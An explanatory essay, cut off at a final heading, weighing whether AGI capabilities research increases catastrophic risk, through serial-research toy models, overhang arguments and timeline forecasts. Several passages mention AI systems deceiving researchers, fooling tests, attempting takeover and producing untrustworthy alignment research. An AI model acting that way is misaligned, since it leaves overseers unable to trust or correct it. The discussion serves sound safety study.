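# Whether work on AGI capabilities increases risk, and how safety concerns redirect researchers

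## What capabilities work and net risk mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a handful of other companies are trying to build one. Some researchers fear that such a system would escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and they disagree about whether they should help build it. One camp holds that they should not, because any work that brings AGI closer raises the danger. The other replies that AGI will come anyway, and that things will go worse if only people without these fears build it.

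A gifted graduate student in computer science who shares the fear could join a leading AI company and help make its models stronger. She could instead research how to keep AI systems safe, turn to mathematics, or leave AI for a field like epidemiology.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AGI, would tell her not to strengthen the models. His reasoning, which his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up from his notes, is that the whole field would ideally stop moving towards AGI until it understood how to control the result. No one can make that happen, but a researcher who declines to hasten AGI still gives everyone a little more time, even if no one else follows. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives much the same advice to people considering a job at a frontier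 company (one that builds the most capable models). It argues that no company has described a workable way to control a system smarter than people, and that one more researcher would barely improve the odds.

On this view, she does no harm by leaving AI. Safety research is also welcome, as long as it doesn't make the models much more capable. One way to look for a theory of control is through agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents. Soares also wants experiments on existing systems, whose abilities he thinks are already far ahead of anyone's understanding of them.

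*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* gives the opposite advice ("timelines" are estimates of how long until AGI exists). It argues that if worried people stay out of the companies, the companies will hire fewer safety researchers and pay less attention to safety research done elsewhere. Governments will then consult a profession in which hardly anyone senior thinks there is a problem. On this view, it is a loss when a young scientist skips a doctorate in AI for fear of publishing something useful. It is also a loss when researchers retreat into mathematics to avoid anything a company could use, because a theory of how to build a general intelligence safely will have to include a good deal about how to build one at all.

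The careers organisation 80,000 Hours takes a middle position in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Its verdict is "it's complicated", and it kept that verdict when it revised the article in August 2024. It advises against work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards very powerful AI, but allows exceptions where the work reduces risk by more than it adds.

This discussion is about what one person should do, which is a separate question from whether everyone should stop. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* distinguishes limits that governments impose on everybody, halts that companies agree among themselves, and withdrawal, in which individuals stay away from AI work or keep their results private. It argues against withdrawal. A person can favor a pause and still hold a role at an AI company. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI, but he wants a pause, according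 to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). In November 2026, Christiano spoke of a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster could kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### The disputed border

Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing catastrophe. It includes alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend, as well as work such as protecting trained models from theft. Pessimism about control is the view that AGI built with foreseeable methods would probably escape human control. People can hold or reject this view whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2060.

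The terms "main effect" and "aims" make the first two definitions hard to apply consistently. Work can aim to improve safety but also advance capabilities, and people then classify it differently.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. 80,000 Hours notes that most people in the field consider this an alignment technique, and it has helped developers control their models. It has also arguably sped up the whole field, because a model that does what its users want is more valuable to them, and other people then build on it.

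There are similar arguments about interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained network. Soares supports it, but asks researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance the most capable systems. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* also quotes Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, whose simplest advice is to work on a safer topic. A commenter on the essay points out that neither side had called for a halt to all interpretability work, and would weigh each project and each publication separately.

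People disagree about which kinds of non-safety work do most to speed up AI. In 2024, 80,000 Hours judged that training ever larger models did most to hasten powerful AI, and that refining a finished model or building products on it did less. Mowshowitz was more worried about products because they bring in the money that pays for the next model, a point 80,000 Hours concedes. The 2024 ranking is also dated. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists initial training as only one of four drivers of progress that have kept working. The others are reinforcement learning, extra computation while the model answers, and software that lets it act as an agent. An engineer who joined a company to work only on agent software may therefore be contributing more to AI progress than she supposed.

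### Net risk as a difference between two worlds

Labels matter less once the question is what the student's work changes. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if she does it and what would have happened if she had not. Applied to catastrophe, that gives:

net risk = (chance of catastrophe if she takes the post) − (chance of catastrophe if she does not)

A positive figure means the researcher's work increases risk. The second term must include what she would do instead and who would fill her post. Because the figure is net, finding a benefit doesn't show that the work reduces risk overall. Bensinger, speaking for Soares, grants that capabilities progress can help alignment in several ways but still thinks it is harmful on balance.

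Her work can change this difference by making AGI arrive sooner, or by affecting how much people know about safety by then, who builds it, or which other dangers its arrival adds or removes.

80,000 Hours thinks that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies bring powerful AI sooner, including those in marketing and investor relations, because success there pays for research. An earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research and for writing laws, though nobody knows how much less. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* asks how much all the withdrawal combined slows AI down, but doesn't give an answer. Bensinger claims that individuals can lengthen timelines, without saying by how much.

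Safety knowledge is a separate quantity because it depends on how fast people learn as well as how long they have. Capabilities work leaves less time but may speed up learning, since it produces stronger systems to study. Soares thinks this is a bad trade because, in his view, alignment most needs serial time, meaning calendar time for steps that must be done one after another.

Who builds AGI matters if some companies would handle it better than others. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic, which wrote a policy in 2023 tying its development of stronger models to safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable documents within about a year. This is some evidence that a careful company can lead its rivals to take similar steps, though writing such policies falls far short of making AGI safe. Bensinger and Soares accept that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI took the danger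 more seriously than other AI developers of the time, but they deny that this comes close to outweighing the harm of having another company in the race. Their view depends heavily on pessimism about control, because if even the most careful developer would probably lose control of AGI, changing who builds it would reduce the risk very little.

Net risk also includes the dangers AGI would add or remove, apart from loss of control over AGI itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worries in the Mother Jones article about systems that could very quickly develop novel weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, however, argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a superintelligence, an intellect well beyond the human level, could advise on policy and speed up defences against other technologies. Delaying superintelligence would leave people facing those technologies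 without such help.

Some invented figures show how these routes combine. Suppose that a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, and that the student's engineering brings AGI one day closer. The lost day adds about 0.0055 points of risk. Suppose also that from inside the company she could win a safeguard that cuts the risk by 0.01 points. If she is sure to win it, her net effect is good. If she has an even chance, the expected benefit falls to 0.005 points and her net effect is slightly bad. Nobody knows the real values, and modest changes in them can change whether her net effect is good or bad. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* calls one researcher's contribution to safety negligible, but that doesn't help without asking whether her contribution to capabilities is just as small.

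### Why the answer varies

A person's specific job probably makes the largest difference to whether their work adds to net risk. Someone who protects a company's models from theft, or tests them for dangerous abilities, may reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Making the next model larger mainly speeds up AGI development.

The risk also depends on who takes the job. If the work is harmful, a better engineer does more harm, so skill is a reason for caution. 80,000 Hours also warns that colleagues may gradually talk a newcomer out of her worries for reasons she would not endorse, and that pay which rewards long service makes it hard to quit. The reader who replied to *I Would Have Solved Alignment* suggests that someone who joins OpenAI keep revisiting the decision, asking what she is working on and whether she has argued for the things she went there to argue for. Whether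 she would actually leave if the answers were bad also changes the risk of joining.

The risk from capabilities work depends partly on when it is done. Bensinger says Soares objects to capabilities work now, not forever. Soares thinks AGI is essential to a good long-term future, and that once people are confident of a good outcome, the sooner it arrives the better. But a "hardware overhang" could make early progress safer than the same progress made later. If research slows while the world's stock of computer chips keeps growing, a later breakthrough could draw on a large amount of idle hardware and advance very fast, leaving less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones without being dangerous.

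### The order in which technologies arrive

Much of this rests on Bostrom's idea of differential technological development. He argued in 2002 that the world probably cannot prevent a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, and that a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed holding back dangerous technologies and advancing beneficial ones, particularly any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, that means speeding up vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

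Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, although the idea is now used to argue against capabilities work. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point regardless, and that having it early would reduce other risks. It could shorten the dangerous gap between the first nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

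That argument compares superintelligence with other technologies. Soares applies the same principle to two kinds of work on AI, and asks whether alignment or capabilities should get ahead. The two answers are compatible in principle, but they imply different choices for a student if the risk from AGI depends on when it comes. Even if we must face the danger eventually, as Bostrom argues, that is no reason to hurry if ten more years of preparation would make it much smaller.

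### How near AGI is

At the end of 2026, forecasts for AGI and similar milestones range from 2027 to the second half of the century. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main new evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. But Anthropic redacted the most important data behind that estimate, and OpenAI found only a small speed-up on a similar measure of its own models, as Mother Jones reported. Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of an automated researcher in 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*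 (2026), whereas in December 2025 he said five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, gives AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought AGI was 80% likely before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the expert panel's median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Definitions explain some of the gap between forecasts, since the panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found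 that experts had expected too little progress and company leaders slightly too much. This counts somewhat against the latest dates, although 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2050.

This spread in forecasts makes it hard for the student to plan. If she begins a five-year doctorate in mathematics now, she will finish in 2031. That is years too late to affect how anyone builds AGI on the earliest forecasts, but on the panel's median it leaves her nearly two decades to use what she has learned. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if 2027 passes without AGI, and few careers avoid both problems.

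## The argument that safety research needs a head start

Ten students who share the work of a five-year doctorate in mathematics can't finish it in six months, because each topic builds on an earlier one. Soares's case against capabilities work rests largely on the claim that much of alignment research is like this. The argument goes:

1. Methods for controlling AGI have to work when people first run a system that could cause a catastrophe.
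2. Researchers need time to find those methods, and hiring more researchers can make up for only part of that time.
3. Capabilities work makes the dangerous system arrive sooner, which leaves less time.
4. Capabilities work therefore raises the risk, unless it helps safety by more than the lost time costs.

Few people dispute that capabilities work shortens the time available for safety research. The disagreement is over whether control has to work on the first attempt, how much of the research has to happen in sequence, and how much capabilities work adds to safety knowledge.

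### Soares's toy model

Soares illustrates the trade with invented numbers. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, Soares says, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with one in ten of them doing the right work half the time (1,800 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 900). The other 100 person-years consist of four 25-year lines of research. All four can run at once, but the steps within each have to be done in order, so none can take less than 25 years.

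If AGI is 26 years away and work starts today, the four serial lines of research finish with a year to spare. Now suppose that some capabilities work brings AGI two years closer, but also gets all 900 person-years of parallel research done. When AGI arrives in year 24, researchers have completed those 900 person-years plus 4 × 24 = 96 person-years of serial research. That is 99.6% of the 1,000 needed, but they still fail because each serial line is a year short.

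The result depends heavily on how long the serial lines are:

| Length of each serial line | AGI in 26 years | AGI in 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | done, 6 years to spare | done, 4 years to spare |
| 25 years | done, 1 year to spare | 1 year short |
| 30 years | 4 years short | 6 years short |

Losing two years causes failure only if the lines of research take between 24 and 26 years. If they take 20, researchers still finish in time and the extra parallel work only helps. If they take 30, researchers would have failed even without the loss.

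Nobody knows the real length, so the harm from losing those years depends on how likely it is to fall in that gap. If every length from 0 to 50 years is equally likely, the chance that it falls between 24 and 26 is 2 in 50, so the trade lowers the chance of success by four percentage points. Whether the trade is still worth making depends on how likely researchers were to finish the parallel work without it. If there was a 5% chance that they wouldn't, the chance of success is 52% × 95% = 49.4% without the trade and 48% with it, so the trade is bad. If there was a 10% chance, the figures are 46.8% and 48%, so the trade is slightly good. The break-even point is just under 8%. Soares thinks alignment won't run short of parallel labour, which implies a chance well below that. Someone who thinks the field badly lacks people or experiments could accept his whole model and still make the trade.

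He chose 26 years to make the arithmetic clear, and his own median forecast for AGI was much shorter. But he expects that if things go well, it will be partly because AGI took longer than he thought. Delay can therefore appeal even to someone who expects AGI soon, because extra time helps most if AGI comes late enough for researchers to have a chance. If AGI comes in 2027, research that needs ten more years will not finish in time, whether or not one more engineer joins a company.

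### Is safety research more serial than capabilities research?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made a related argument about the whole economy in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He used "Friendly AI" (FAI) to mean, roughly, advanced AI with goals that are good for humanity. He expected FAI research to be more mathematical and to depend more on insight, while unfriendly AI could be cobbled together from many separate pieces and would gain more from raw computing power. A richer world could pay for more teams and more computers, which he thought would help unfriendly AI more than FAI. He said he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in 2035. He didn't recommend trying to slow the economy, since any one person's effect on it would be tiny.

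This claim is stronger than the one Soares needs. Economic growth speeds up both capabilities and safety research, so Yudkowsky has to show that it speeds up capabilities research more. An engineer who works only on capabilities speeds up that research directly. Soares's argument applies to her as long as safety research includes some long series of steps that must be done in order.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai showed how faster economic growth could do harm even if it sped up work on Friendly and unfriendly AI equally. Suppose that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and that the world currently does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. Without growth, unfriendly AI is 100 years away. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it is about 35 years away. In both cases, researchers have done about 100 of the 2,000 units of safety work when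 unfriendly AI arrives, but growth removes about 65 years in which something might have changed the ratio between the two efforts. Yudkowsky added that the movement likely to change that ratio was growing faster than the economy.

Katja Grace argued in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth should help serial research. If productivity rises while the population stays about the same, each researcher gets more done in a lifetime, so one person can do in sequence the work that several would have shared. A self-driving car, for example, gives a researcher more hours to think. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's point about growth, but it has less force against Soares. An engineer who improves an AI model doesn't necessarily give safety researchers more hours, though she does if they can use the model as a tool.

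Paul Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's argument relied on too many separate claims. He listed five:

- The most important thing about the future is whether AI is friendly.
- AI will arrive soon, and relevant work on it has already begun.
- The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
- What makes that theory hard, compared with building unfriendly AI, is mostly its serial depth.
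- A small boost to the economy noticeably changes how parallel AI work is.

Christiano thought that none of the five claims deserved more than even odds, and he put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes. He gave odds between 2:1 and 4:1 that safety contains problems that depend heavily on insight and are unusually hard to divide among researchers, and conceded that this was the weakest part of his case. An engineer choosing a job in 2026 can ignore the claim about the economy, and hardly anyone now doubts that relevant work has begun, but the two claims about theory are as uncertain as they were.

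Other readers doubted that the two fields differ much. One commenter on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let people divide naturally serial work, and that mathematicians have explored new areas quickly as a result. Another thought that chip development was more likely to be serially limited than safety research, because heavy funding has probably used up its easy gains from parallel work. The claim that safety research is harder to parallelize has also circulated with little support. Someone posted *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* after seeing Yudkowsky make the claim several times but failing to find an article that explained it. People replied with the 2013 post and an interview in which Christiano seems to reject the claim.

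### Evidence for long serial lines

Soares draws his evidence from the history of science. He doubts that a crowd could have produced Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without someone going off for years to rethink the basic concepts. He thinks fields often develop around ideas that are slightly wrong, until a new generation learns enough of the technical material to see the problem while still young enough to replace the ideas. If alignment needs three rounds of this, it won't get them in five years, however many people join, and Soares considers even 25 years optimistic.

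Quantum mechanics fits this pattern. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and physicists had no general theory until 1925 and 1926, although many of the best were looking for one. General relativity is a less clear case. Einstein had the first idea in 1907 and the final equations in 1915, only eight years later, but he used a kind of geometry that Bernhard Riemann had presented in 1854, and counting from Riemann makes it 61 years. How long a serial line of research takes depends on how much of it other people have already finished for their own reasons, and nobody knows how much of a theory of alignment already exists in work done for other purposes.

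MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, gives an example from AI itself. Most neural networks once used an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, to compute each artificial neuron's output. The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is simpler and usually makes large networks easier to train, but it took decades to become popular. This shows that a simple answer can take a long time to find. It doesn't show that the delay was serial, since few people worked on neural networks for much of that period and their computers were slow. The example also concerns slow progress in capabilities, so it gives little support to the claim that safety progresses more slowly.

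All these examples come from problems that turned out to need new concepts, but alignment may not need any. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, fifteen years before Ludwig Prandtl published his theory of how a finite wing produces lift. They managed without it partly because they could crash a glider, repair it and try again.

Soares accepts that some alignment research is easy to divide among many people. Many researchers can observe the behavior of existing models at once, and many could one day study the first artificial mind. He thinks the part that has to be done in sequence is the theory of minds and goals that would let people aim an AGI reliably. Success with the work that can be divided therefore doesn't refute him, which makes his view hard to test. History makes it plausible that alignment has a serial part, but it is almost no help in judging whether that part takes 3 years or 30.

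### Does the first attempt have to succeed?

In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky contrasts the real situation with one in which people have a hundred years and unlimited retries, as scientists usually do. He doesn't say that aligning AGI is impossible, but he thinks people have to succeed on the "first critical try", because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. His 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides time into Before and After an AI is able to kill everyone. According to a passage that *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces, developers have to align the AI Before, and the alignment has to carry over to the conditions After.

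His later essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence) compares this with launching a space probe. NASA's Mars Observer went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes and understood the physics well, but no test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months. Remote repairs are only a partial safeguard. The Viking 1 lander could accept software updates by radio, but in 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so it could receive no more updates.

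Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), ties the idea to the first moment when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. He would like to prevent any single system from ever being in that position. He also notes that people can learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, such as a takeover attempt that is caught, and that complicated things sometimes work the first time if people have practised in safer, similar enough conditions, as with the moon landing. Christiano and the researcher Sam Marks make much the same point in remarks that a commenter collected under *Irretrievability*. Marks thinks AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to correct the problem.

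Yudkowsky replies that he never denied any of this. Researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems and still fail disastrously with the first one that could overpower humanity. He thinks the change from a system that couldn't do so to one that could is far bigger than the change from a NASA test chamber to space. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because someone who would steal the billion may still repay the ten dollars.

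*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, written in the spring, argues that the change may come in small steps. Developers would then need methods that carry over from each version to the next, rather than methods that work on both GPT-3, from 2020, and GPT-5.4. One commenter objects that a small increase in ability can produce a large increase in danger. A model might behave well in every version until one is just capable enough to fool the tests, even if that version is no bigger an improvement than the others.

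The two sides mostly agree that there could be a first attempt that has to succeed. As another commenter on *Irretrievability* says, they disagree about how much of what people learn beforehand will still hold during that attempt. Neither space probes nor the moon landing can show how much will hold for AI.

Even if the first attempt has to succeed, preparing for it might not take decades. The United States landed people on the moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. But the engineers already had Newton's mechanics, which was almost three centuries old, and they could use it to show that the plan could work. Yudkowsky thinks alignment has no such theory yet. Without one, being as cautious as NASA would mostly mean not launching.

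### Late mobilisation

Some people who take the danger seriously still doubt that safety work has to start early. They argue that if 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in under 50 years, a large part of the AI field could solve it in a fraction of that time. The small group's work would total at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 person-years, which 5,000 researchers could match in six months. These skeptics also expect the field to switch to safety once AGI looks close, because prominent people who had thought the work premature would change their minds and companies would have an obvious reason to fund it.

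The calculation works only if nearly all the research can run in parallel. In Soares's model, 5,000 people would still need 25 years. He also expects little time to be left once AGI is visibly close, even if the leading developer wants to wait. Several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, researchers publish their results, companies guard their secrets badly, and excited people talk themselves into going ahead. Wei Dai had a further doubt about who would join. He thought the world had plenty of technical talent to recruit for safety but much less untapped philosophical talent, and he considered choosing an AI's goals a largely philosophical problem.

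By 2026, part of the prediction has come true. Safety research was a tiny field in 2013, and the leading AI companies now employ teams to do it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in AI, warn publicly about extinction. But the prediction was that a large portion of the field would switch to safety, and most researchers still work on other things, even though some forecasters expect AGI within a year or two. Results may have lagged too. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reads Anthropic's own reports as showing less and less assurance that its newest models are aligned, because its tests aren't keeping up with them. The essay's author hadn't read those reports but found this quite possible. Together, these are evidence against counting on a last-minute rescue. They are weaker evidence about research that has to be done in sequence, because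 nobody has yet tried putting most of the field on the problem.

Capabilities work also removes the last years available for safety research, when the field is largest. If the number of safety researchers doubles every three years, about a fifth of all safety work is done in the last year. But if people join the field because AI has become impressive, faster capabilities progress also brings them in earlier, which offsets much of the loss.

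### If AI systems do the research

In one version of the argument for late mobilisation, the extra researchers are AI systems. If 100 to 500 of them, not much cleverer than people, thought 1,200 times as fast, they would get through 50 years of work in about 15 days. Their speed matters more than their number, because a million copies working at human speed would still take 25 years to finish each of Soares's serial lines of research, while a single fast system might need about a week.

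People would probably slow this down. If the AI systems did 90% of a 25-year line of research at 1,200 times human speed, and people had to do or check the remaining 10% at their own pace, the AI systems' share would take about a week and the human share two and a half years. Cutting the human share to 1% would bring the total down to about three months, but then people would be checking very little of the work of systems they don't yet know how to trust. Experiments would add more delay if someone had to train a new model and wait for the result.

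Capabilities research faces the same limits. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological …* describes several ways that AI systems could speed up AI research once they take it over, besides adding more simulated researchers. Each system might develop good research judgement much faster than a person does. AI systems presumably wouldn't leave a company to found a competitor, and developers could make a group of them think in more varied ways than a group of people does. None of these advantages is specific to safety research.

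If AI systems speed up capabilities and safety research equally, safety researchers get more done each month but have less time overall. They lose out if the systems are better at improving AI than at aligning it. Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagree about whether this is already happening. One says that models are much worse at conceptual research than at writing software, because developers can easily check whether code works and train on the result. Another points to published cases of AI systems doing useful safety research, though the first replies that these aren't the kind of work that aligning a superintelligence needs.

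Handing alignment research to AI systems may also bring the deadline closer. A commenter on *Irretrievability* notes that if people plan to leave alignment to AI systems, several moments could count as the first critical try. One is the handover itself. If the systems are subtly untrustworthy by then, their alignment research may be too, and people will have to notice this while the systems produce research many times faster than people can read it. Human researchers would no longer need to finish Soares's four lines themselves, but they would need to know how to judge the systems that finish them before AGI is powerful enough to overpower anyone.

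## The argument that safety research needs capable systems to study

Kaj Sotala used to research AI strategy, including how quickly an AI might become superintelligent and how that could lead to disaster. He gave it up because every conclusion depended on guesses about what AGI would be like, and one wrong guess could make a whole paper worthless. In *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* (2022), he argues that alignment researchers have the same problem, because they can't align AGI until they know how it works, which will take more capabilities research.

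His main evidence is deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that produced today's AI. Before it became widely used, nobody could experiment on large language models. By 2022, the nonprofit Redwood Research was studying them, hoping its results would apply to more powerful systems. If deep learning had come later and led to AGI faster, Redwood would have had less time for this research.

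Sotala also discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. When people asked about topics it had no information on, it produced confident nonsense, which gave researchers a simple kind of deception to study. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix this, so its capabilities researchers did something close to alignment work. Sotala suspects that alignment needs abilities that the systems of 2022 lacked. Sincerely wanting to help a friend requires some idea of what the friend wants, and he didn't think anyone could yet build that understanding into a machine. Models have since become much better at working out what people want, though that doesn't show they will act on it.

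One commenter objects that most capabilities research produces very little understanding, like trying out a new engine design and learning only that it runs surprisingly well. To understand the engine, researchers have to measure the temperature, pressure and friction inside. The reply is that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist yet. The history of steam power supports this, since Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712 and Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. But engineers could learn from boiler explosions because each one killed a limited number of people, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky think a failed AGI would leave nobody to learn from it.

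### Building AGI and its ethics together

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt reached a similar conclusion ten years before Sotala. They worked on OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and Goertzel had already rejected MIRI's pessimism in an essay on what he called its "Scary Idea". In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they argued that nobody will be able to guarantee that an AGI is good for humanity, so people should look for ways to improve the odds.

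One of Goertzel and Pitt's proposals is to develop AGI and the theory of its ethics side by side. At each stage, researchers would use what they learned from the latest systems to revise both the theory and the designs. This works only if AGI develops slowly enough for the theory to keep up, and Goertzel and Pitt doubted that governments would enforce a slow pace. They therefore proposed starting serious development soon, reasoning that the same ideas would produce results more slowly in 2012 than in 2022 because computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving. They also feared that if developers who cared about ethics waited too long, others who didn't could later rush ahead by brute force.

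In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt saw no danger of practical work outpacing ethical theory. That is much harder to believe in 2026. Their reasoning still implies that AGI research is slower now than it would be with the tools of 2036, but those tools depend partly on AI itself. Chipmakers design chips for AI because AI companies buy them, and AI systems now write a lot of software. Speeding up AGI research today therefore also speeds up the development of those tools.

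### The overhang argument

Sotala, Goertzel and Pitt all worry that AI progress will be more sudden if it comes later. One reason is the hardware overhang described earlier. If chips keep getting cheaper while AI research slows down, developers can use the extra computing power all at once when research speeds up again.

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay against a government-imposed pause, estimates how much more computing power the same budget would buy after a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 2⁴ = 16 times over a ten-year pause and 2⁸ = 256 times over twenty years. Governments could make the jump less sudden by lifting the pause gradually, but she doubts they would do this carefully.

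Leading companies have been increasing the computing power of their largest training runs much faster than chips get cheaper, mainly by spending more. If that power grows fourfold a year, a 16-fold increase takes two years. If a ten-year pause ended in a 16-fold jump, developers would reach that level eight years later than they would have without the pause. Safety researchers would have eight more years before systems of that size arrived, but they would lose the two years in which they could have studied the systems in between. The jump would be larger if investors also spent the money they had held back during the pause.

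Unused techniques can also build up. Christiano argued that people who avoid a useful training method will spend longer underestimating what AI models can do, so progress will be slower at first and then more abrupt once they realise their mistake. The safety researcher Rohin Shah worried that a build-up of cheap computing power and efficient algorithms would make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over. The AI safety company Conjecture quotes both of them in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) and rejects their reasoning.

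Conjecture replies that using up an overhang of techniques requires discovering new capabilities, which brings AGI closer. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone knew about this outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game run on a language model. Once the technique became widely known, companies trained models to use it and the models became much more capable. Conjecture treats those few years as a useful delay. But this was also an overhang of the kind Christiano described, since capabilities rose quickly once people noticed the technique. It caused no catastrophe, which suggests that some overhangs are harmless.

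Conjecture also warns that a small gain early on an exponential curve has large effects later. An early gain does add more and more to AI capabilities over time, but it needn't bring AGI forward by more than a later gain would. If capabilities double every year, a one-off gain of 10% brings every later level forward by log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 years, or about 50 days, whether the gain comes early or late. The effect is larger if more capable systems also speed up AI research.

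Conjecture's point about incentives is more convincing. Capabilities work brings money and prestige, so people will keep finding plausible reasons why it helps safety. Nobody can predict which new ability will make a model dangerous, either. Conjecture therefore wants overwhelming evidence before anyone speeds up AI for the sake of safety.

The AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that much hardware overhang is left to prevent. In a comment on Sotala's essay, he guesses that people already have enough computing power for AGI and lack only the right algorithms. If so, another ten years of better chips would make little difference to how suddenly AGI arrives. The companies spending heavily on data centres seem to disagree, at least about the kind of AI they are building.

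### Does capabilities work give researchers more time with the right systems?

Byrnes's more basic objection is that capabilities work may bring AGI closer without giving researchers more time with AGI-like systems. He compares this to putting every safety researcher into hibernation for a few years. When they woke up, they could study the systems built in the meantime, but they could have done that without hibernating, and they would have missed whatever they might have learned in those years.

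Another commenter on the essay asks whether people would rather have ten years until AGI but not see the kind of system that will become AGI until the last two, or have six years and be able to study that kind of system throughout.

The answer depends on how much more researchers learn in a year with the right kind of system. Suppose they learn *v* times as much as in a year without it. The ten-year case is then worth 8 + 2*v* and the six-year case 6*v*, so they are equal when *v* = 2. The table also includes Byrnes's hibernation case, in which AGI comes after six years but researchers get only two years with the right kind of system.

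| | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 10 years, right systems for the last 2 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| AGI in 6 years, right systems throughout | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| AGI in 6 years, right systems for the last 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Hastening AGI is worthwhile if researchers have the right systems throughout and learn more than twice as much per year with them as without them. If they still have those systems for only two years, hastening AGI is a loss whatever the value of *v*. The table treats all years as interchangeable, so it doesn't count the harm to research that needs more than six years in sequence, which is the subject of Soares's toy model.

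As of 2026, many researchers think that language models are the kind of system that will become AGI. If so, safety researchers have been able to study the relevant kind of system for years, and hastening AGI now leaves them less time to do so. Otherwise, making language models stronger may not bring the relevant kind of system any closer. Sotala's argument was therefore stronger before language models existed, as a commenter on his essay suspected in 2022.

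### Would safety research stall during a pause?

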